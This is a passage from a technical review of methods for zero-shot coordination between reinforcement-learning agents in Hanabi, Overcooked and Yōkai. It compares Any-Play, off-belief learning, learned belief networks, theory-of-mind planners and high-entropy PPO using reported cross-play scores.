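Lucas and Allen's method, Any-Play, does train a Hanabi agent to predict its partner. One player, the specializer, receives a random number z at the start of each game, which Lucas and Allen call its intent. The other player, the accommodator, has to work out z from how the specializer plays. The prediction loss trains the accommodator's network, and both players also receive a reward based on the prediction:

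r = r_game + λ ln q(z | o)

Here q(z | o) is the probability that the accommodator assigns to the correct number after observing o. The reward encourages the specializer to play differently for each value of z, so the accommodator trains with a varied partner. The Hanabi experiments use up to 64 values of z. Only the accommodator is tested.

Lucas and Allen first tried Any-Play on Alice and Bob's game with the light and the wall. With four possible intents, ten separately trained pairs all learned to remove the wall, and every Alice could play with every Bob. Alice has exactly four moves, and in training she used them all to reveal her intent. Bob could then learn about the animal only when she removed the wall, so he came to trust only what he could see. With two, three, five or six intents, some pairs still relied on private signals, so success depended on the number of intents matching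 the number of moves.

Lucas and Allen tested 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods, running 2,500 games for each pairing. The table shows seven of the methods. SAD builds on IQL and VDN, which are simpler forms of Q-learning.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
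| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

The hidden-card task also raised SAD's score in inter-algorithm cross-play from 7.3 to 13.1. Pairings between SAD agents with and without the task count towards both averages, so the difference comes entirely from the partners they share. But many of those partners were also variants of SAD, and several had learned the same task. With only IQL, VDN and plain SAD agents as partners, agents with the task averaged 5.9. Lucas and Allen give no matching figure for plain SAD, so it is unclear how much the task helped with those partners.

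SAD is also an unusually poor starting point for cross-play. IQL did better than SAD both with partners trained by the same method and with partners trained by other methods, possibly because SAD makes it easier to learn private signals as well as useful ones. The auxiliary task may have had such a large effect partly because SAD left so much room for improvement. Adding the task to IQL would test this.

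Any-Play lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores, the opposite of what Ruhdorfer found for partner prediction in Overcooked self-play. It raised SAD's score with partners from other methods by 3.0 points, or by 1.1 points when the agents were already trained on the hidden-card task. So a method that includes partner prediction can help with new partners in Hanabi. But Any-Play also adds a reward and a varied training partner, the specializer, and either could explain the gain. A control could keep both while preventing the prediction loss from changing the layers that the accommodator uses to play.

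### Why the results differ from Overcooked

Ruhdorfer's and Hu and colleagues' experiments differ in several ways that could affect cross-play.

| | Overcooked self-play | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | Partner's next event, action and activations | Status of the agent's own cards |
| Hidden game state | None | The agent's own hand |
| Baseline cross-play as a share of self-play | 109% and 82% on the two layouts | 11% |
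| Training | PPO, one agent updated at a time when predicting | Q-learning with SAD |
| Test partners | Agents with different prediction tasks | Agents trained by the same method |
| Agents per method | One pair on each layout | Twelve |

The prediction target is the most obvious explanation, since a partner's next move depends on the partner's policy and a card's status does not. An agent that learns about its cards can also act on that knowledge directly, because a playable card is usually worth playing. Knowing that a cook is about to fetch a tomato is less useful to an agent that has never learned what to do instead. But none of these experiments compared the two targets in the same game with the same agents.

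Hidden information makes that comparison harder, because predicting one's own hidden cards has no equivalent in Ruhdorfer's Overcooked kitchens. A Hanabi partner also chooses its moves partly by looking at the agent's hand, so a network trained to predict those moves might learn something about the agent's own cards. That alone could make partner prediction more useful in Hanabi than in Overcooked.

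In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, agents see only part of their surroundings and estimate both where their partner is and how it is behaving. Adding either estimate improved play with new partners, and adding both worked best. This is some evidence that predictions about a partner can help when the partner is partly out of view. But these agents trained with a variety of generated partners, so the result may not hold for self-play.

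How much a prediction task can help depends on the baseline agent. On Asymmetric Advantages, the ordinary Overcooked agent already scored higher with other agents than with itself, whereas SAD agents in Hanabi lost nearly all their points with a new partner. This could explain why prediction produced no large gain in Overcooked, but not why scores fell. Forkel and colleagues found that the bonus for varied actions has a very large effect on cross-play in Overcooked too, so the effect of a prediction task may depend on how that bonus is set in both games.

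The difference in test partners probably matters less, because the Hanabi task also helped with partners trained with other methods. The difference in the number of agents is more likely to matter. One of the twelve Hanabi agents trained with the auxiliary task failed with all the others. A study with only one training run per method might have produced that agent, and its results would then have suggested that the task did not help.

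Two experiments would test whether the prediction target or the game explains the difference in results. In Hanabi, researchers could train SAD agents to predict their partner's next move, their own cards, both or neither. In OvercookedV2, where only one cook can see the recipe, they could train the other cook to predict either the recipe or its partner's next move. If predicting the partner's move lowered cross-play scores in both games while predicting the hidden cards or recipe raised them, the target would be the likely cause. If both tasks helped in both games, hidden information would be a better explanation for the difference.

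## Training methods that keep inferences valid with new partners

The belief update depends on the partner only through π2(a | s), the probability that the partner takes action a in state s. Off-belief learning takes this probability from a fixed reference policy instead of the training partner's policy. Other methods learn it from many partners or derive it from a planning program. High-entropy training discourages agents from settling on arbitrary codes and does not use explicit beliefs.

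### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* treats the past and the future differently. When an agent chooses a move, it assumes that everyone has followed a reference policy, π₀, up to now, and that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. Let h be what the agent has observed, and τ a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of a move a is

Q(a | h) = E[ reward for a + later rewards under π₁ ], with τ drawn from P(τ | h, π₀)

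The agent chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h) / T). The smaller T is, the more strongly the agent favours the move with the highest Q-value.

The usual reference policy picks moves at random. A random player is equally likely to take an action whatever the hidden cards are, so π₀(a | s) cancels out of the belief update and only grounded information remains. But the agent is trained with sensible future play, so it still learns to give useful hints.

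For example, in a version of the game where Alice sees a cat or a dog, the team gets 1 point if Alice ends the game and 0.5 if Bob does. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to move at random. Removing the wall would lose 5 points and gain almost nothing, so she ends the game. With off-belief learning, Alice expects Bob to act sensibly on what he can see. He would learn nothing from the light and would end the game for 0.5 points, so she does better by removing the wall, which is worth 5. In ten separate runs, level-1 agents trained with off-belief learning removed the wall, and they scored 5 with partners from other runs as well as their own.

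Self-play can produce many conventions because the meaning of a hint depends on when players give it, and when they give it depends on what it means. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by computing beliefs from a fixed reference policy, π₀. At the last move of a game, those beliefs determine the value of every action, and therefore the policy. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier move, back to the first. A given π₀ and temperature T therefore produce exactly one policy, π₁, so agents from separate training runs should play as well together as with copies of themselves.

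This proof applies only if players take turns. When two players choose levers at the same time, there is no past action to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can convert simultaneous moves into a sequence and hide each move until all the players have chosen, but the order may affect the policy. Overcooked would need this change because both cooks act at once.

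The new policy can become the reference for another round of training. A level-2 agent interprets actions as if a level-1 player had taken them. Level-1 players share useful facts, so the agent can infer more from their hints than the rules guarantee. It can also learn from what they don't do. For example, if a partner avoids a move that looked helpful, the partner has probably seen a reason to avoid it.

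### Off-belief learning in Hanabi

Hanabi has too many possible histories to calculate these beliefs exactly, so the method trains a network to estimate them:

1. Random players play many games. From the records, a belief network learns to predict a player's hand from what that player has observed.
2. A new agent plays. At each of its moves, the program draws a possible hand from the belief network and makes the same move in an imaginary game where the agent holds that hand.
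3. The partner, which also uses the new policy, replies in the imaginary game.
4. The agent learns from the rewards in the imaginary game and its own estimate of what it will earn from its next turn onwards.
5. When training ends, the new policy replaces the random players as the reference, and the process starts again.

The belief network predicts the agent's own hidden cards, similar to SAD's auxiliary task. However, it is trained on games played by the reference policy, so it can't learn a private code that two agents develop while training together.

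The table gives average scores over five training runs. Rank Bot and Color Bot are the agents that prefer rank hints and colour hints.

| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 scored 20.92 without conventions, so grounded information is enough to earn most of the points in Hanabi. The cards it played support the claim that it used no conventions. Both colour and rank were known for more than 60% of them, and only the rank was known for another 28%. *Off-Belief Learning* found that the cards in this second group were safe to play whatever their colour.

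Later levels gained about three points by inferring more from their partners' moves. They also scored about 16 with Clone Bot, which imitates people, up from less than 14 at level 1. But the gap between self-play and cross-play scores grew from 0.07 to 0.34 points. Scores with Rank Bot also fell after level 2, while scores with Color Bot kept rising. The higher levels had developed conventions that suited some partners better than others.

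In three-player Hanabi, level 4 averaged 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for other-play. The advantage was smaller with Clone Bot as the partner, where the best level scored 14.09 and other-play scored 12.18.

### Beliefs learned from many partners

Muglich and colleagues also tested whether generalized beliefs, which a network learns from several partners' games, improve play with an unfamiliar agent.

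They randomly chose six of their 13 SAD agents, trained a belief network on those agents' games, and trained a best-response agent to play with the same six. A second version of the best-response agent also received the belief network's internal state as input. The other seven SAD agents served as new partners. They repeated this with 12 other-play agents, six for training and six for testing.

They also tried adding search. Before each move, the program sampled possible hands from the belief network and simulated the rest of the game 200 times for every legal move, with partners chosen at random from the six training agents. It then made the move with the highest average score.

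| New partners | Agents that supplied the beliefs | Plain best response | With search | With belief input | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | SAD | 10.29 | 12.01 | 12.36 | 12.47 |
| Other-play | Other-play | 17.49 | 18.31 | 18.30 | 18.41 |
| Other-play | SAD | 17.49 | 18.54 | 18.11 | 18.99 |

The belief input added about two points with new SAD partners, and Muglich and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce such a difference with a probability below 0.0001. With other-play partners, it added 0.8 points and the probability was about 0.06. Search raised the plain agent's score by a similar amount. Search helped less when the beliefs came from a single SAD agent, raising the score with SAD partners only to 11.32, though that difference could also be due to chance.

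Even 12.36 is only about half what SAD agents score in self-play. Pairs of SAD agents averaged 6.26 in cross-play, so training with six partners seems to have added about four points and the belief input about two, although the averages cover different pairings. Better beliefs also help the agent interpret its partner's hints, but they don't help the partner, which has had no such training, interpret the agent's hints.

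The last row of the table is encouraging because beliefs learned from SAD agents helped with other-play partners. But the other-play agents had also trained with SAD, so the two populations shared a training method. Each result also depends on one random choice of six training partners.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) takes a similar approach with BEACON, which sorts recorded Hanabi games into groups by convention and trains a specialist agent for each group. BEACON then adapts by simulating alternative moves from positions that fit its current beliefs. Mirakhor reports the best zero-shot coordination so far in two- and three-player Hanabi, with as little as a fifth of the training used by strong methods that learn only by playing. With human partners, BEACON did about as well as a leading play-only method. The reduction in training may matter more than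 the scores, since Hanabi scores were already close to their limit when agents trained with the same method but different random seeds played together.

### Inferring intentions from an explicit model

An agent can also interpret its partner without training data. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, built agents that work out a partner's intention from a planning program. Their game was inspired by Overcooked and added a chopping step.

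The basic agent is a planner that divides cooking into jobs, such as picking up an onion or serving soup. It gives each job a value, subtracts one point for every step needed to reach it, and usually chooses the job with the highest remaining value. It then takes a shortest path there. It does not take its partner's goals into account.

The theory-of-mind agent uses the same planner to interpret its partner. For each possible job g, it asks how likely a cook heading for that job would be to take the action a that the partner has just taken in situation s. It starts with all jobs equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

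P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | g, s)

Suppose a cook has two possible jobs, and would step left with probability 0.8 if heading for the onions and 0.1 if heading for the serving counter. Seeing one step left then raises the probability that the cook is heading for the onions from 50% to 89%. If the agent infers that its partner is heading for the job the agent had chosen, and the partner is closer, the agent switches to another job.

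Lim and colleagues had 111 people play in five kitchens with a basic planner, a theory-of-mind agent or another person, and also paired the agents with each other. A soup was worth 150 points when the order arrived and lost one point per step of delay. Replacing a basic planner with a theory-of-mind agent raised the team's average score by 121.8 points when the partner was a person, 60.9 when it was another theory-of-mind agent and 26.8 when it was a basic planner. Pairs of people still scored highest.

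This partner model transfers well because it depends on cooks walking towards what they want, which most do. The gains were largest in kitchens with long distances between jobs, where duplicated trips waste the most time. They were smaller in two kitchens where, as in Asymmetric Advantages, each cook was better placed for part of the work.

Using distance to decide who gives way also avoids the problem Mu and colleagues found with matching depths of reasoning. If both agents want the same onion, both can see who is closer, so only one gives it up. In simulated teams of up to four, theory-of-mind agents helped more when their teammates had the same ability.

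The rule for giving way may account for part of the improvement. Lim and colleagues did not test a simpler agent that leaves every job to whichever cook is closer, without inferring intentions. The tests with artificial partners favoured the theory-of-mind agent because those partners used the same planner that it used to interpret them, so the results with people are stronger evidence.

Because the model was written by hand, the designers had to list every job and give it a value, and these agents could not discover new strategies. Some human pairs learned to pass chopped onions across the chopping board, which none of the agents could do.

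### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents, which had no theory-of-mind objective, use independent PPO. Each player learns from its own observations and treats its partner as part of the environment. As is common with PPO, they earn a bonus for varied actions:

bonus = α H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy, and α sets the size of the bonus. A large α discourages an agent from always choosing the same one of several equally good actions. This probably makes it harder for a pair to develop an arbitrary code. If α is too large, though, the agent's play becomes too random to be useful.

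In two-player Hanabi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report Forkel's scores as 24.48 in self-play and 24.47 in cross-play. The cross-play score is about 0.7 points higher than that of level 4 off-belief learning.

### Yōkai

Yōkai is a cooperative game in which players group face-down cards by colour. The main version in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' study has two players, nine cards and three colours. On each turn, a player does the following:

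1. looks at two cards without showing them to the other player
2. moves one card, keeping every card connected to the rest
3. turns over a hint card, or places one that is already face up on a colour card

A hint shows one or two colours, and players can no longer move the card beneath it. The rules let players place a hint on a card of the wrong colour, so hints are less reliable than in Hanabi.

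Players can also learn from each other's moves. Suppose a player knows that one card is blue and sees the partner look at that card and another, then put them side by side. The other card is probably blue too.

Instead of taking a turn, a player can end the game. If every colour forms a single group, the team wins and scores

5 × hints still face down + 2 × hints turned over but not placed + correct hints − wrong hints

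If any colour is still divided, the team scores nothing. There are four hint cards, so a team that takes all eight turns and places every hint correctly scores 4. A team that stops after six turns with three hints placed correctly and one still face down scores 8. To stop early, players have to be confident about cards they may not have seen.

The researchers trained 12 seeds for each setting and tested them over 5,000 games. To separate coordination from memory, they let each agent keep seeing the colours of cards it had already looked at. The table shows average scores and the percentage of games that agents ended early and won.

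| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early wins, self-play | Early wins, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% |
| High-entropy PPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 68% | 43% |
| Level 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 69% | 38% |
| Level 3 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 73% | 41% |
| Level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% |
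| Level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 80% | 47% |

Every method did much worse in cross-play, where agents play with partners from other training runs. Agents ended fewer games early and were wrong more often when they did. High-entropy agents ended 96% of self-play games early and won 99% of those, but in cross-play they ended 68% early and won 69% of those. Other-play agents were more reliable, winning 83% of the cross-play games they ended early.

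### Why the ranking changed

In Hanabi, high-entropy PPO had the best cross-play score, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play. In Yōkai, other-play came first and off-belief learning last. Other-play's lead over high-entropy PPO in Yōkai is uncertain, because the gap is 0.7 points and the standard error of high-entropy PPO's score is 0.8. Its lead over off-belief learning is much clearer.

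The rules of Yōkai probably explain some of off-belief learning's difficulty. A random player places hints without regard to the colours underneath, so a level-1 agent can learn nothing about the colours from its partner's hints, whereas in Hanabi even a random player's hints have to be true. Level-2 agents should be able to trust hints in Yōkai because level-1 players lose points for wrong ones, but they scored only slightly higher than level-1 agents in self-play and no higher in cross-play.

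In theory, off-belief learning has a single solution, so there should be no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In Yōkai, the gap was between 1.7 and 2.3 points at every level, so the networks evidently did not reach that solution. Training was also harder because a player takes four separate actions in a turn. Each imaginary game had to continue for eight steps instead of two, and memory limits meant the researchers could run only a quarter as many games in parallel. A larger training run might have done better.

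Other-play's cross-play score depended on the choice of symmetries and on the entropy bonus. Players in Yōkai can form conventions about places, such as gathering cards in a particular corner, as well as about colours. Shuffling only the colours gave a score of 2.1, while rotating only each player's view of the board gave 4.8, the same as doing both. With both relabellings but a small entropy bonus (α = 0.01), other-play scored only 1.1. It did best at α = 0.05 and failed completely at 0.08.

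With three players, ordinary PPO averaged 7.8 in self-play and 0.2 in cross-play, while other-play averaged 3.0 and 1.2. High-entropy agents scored 0.9 in both. They learned to end the game immediately, which wins only when the cards happen to start in the right groups. With four players, every method averaged less than one point, and ordinary PPO scored zero in the original 16-card game.

Other-play also did poorly when agents had to remember the cards themselves, scoring zero with the standard network and 0.3 with a network designed for longer memory. Five people who played 25 games without any memory aid averaged 5.7 and won 65% of games early. The sample is very small, but the best artificial agents averaged 4.8 in cross-play even with perfect memory.

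### Do accurate beliefs carry over to strangers?

To examine the agents' beliefs, the Yōkai researchers trained linear probes to read each card's colour from the numbers in an agent's memory. They trained the probes on 80% of an agent's self-play games, then tested them on the remaining 20% and on games with partners from other runs.

In self-play, the probes identified colours better than chance for every method, but their accuracy consistently fell in cross-play. For cards that an agent had not looked at, the probes beat chance only with other-play and off-belief learning. High-entropy agents still had a higher average cross-play score than off-belief agents, even though the probes could not read information about those cards from their memory, so readable beliefs did not always accompany good coordination.

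Accuracy could have dropped even if the agents' beliefs did not get worse. The probes had learned only from self-play, and an agent may store the same information differently in the unfamiliar situations that a new partner creates. A new partner's moves may also reveal less about the cards, so even a perfect observer would be less accurate. Training new probes on cross-play games would address the first possibility. For the second, researchers could compare the agents with a belief network trained on those same games, as Muglich and colleagues did in Hanabi.

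In off-belief learning in Yōkai, the belief network trained on level-1 games was much more accurate than the one trained on random games, partly because level-1 players' moves probably reveal more. But the level-2 agents that learned with the more accurate network averaged 2.1 in cross-play, compared with 2.3 for level-1 agents.

Accurate beliefs in self-play are not good evidence that an agent will have accurate beliefs with new partners, because that depends on whether the partners behave as the agent assumes. In Hanabi, off-belief learning agents trained with different seeds played well together because they interpreted actions through nearly the same reference policy. When level-4 agents played with Rank Bot, which follows different conventions, they scored more than nine points lower than they did with each other.
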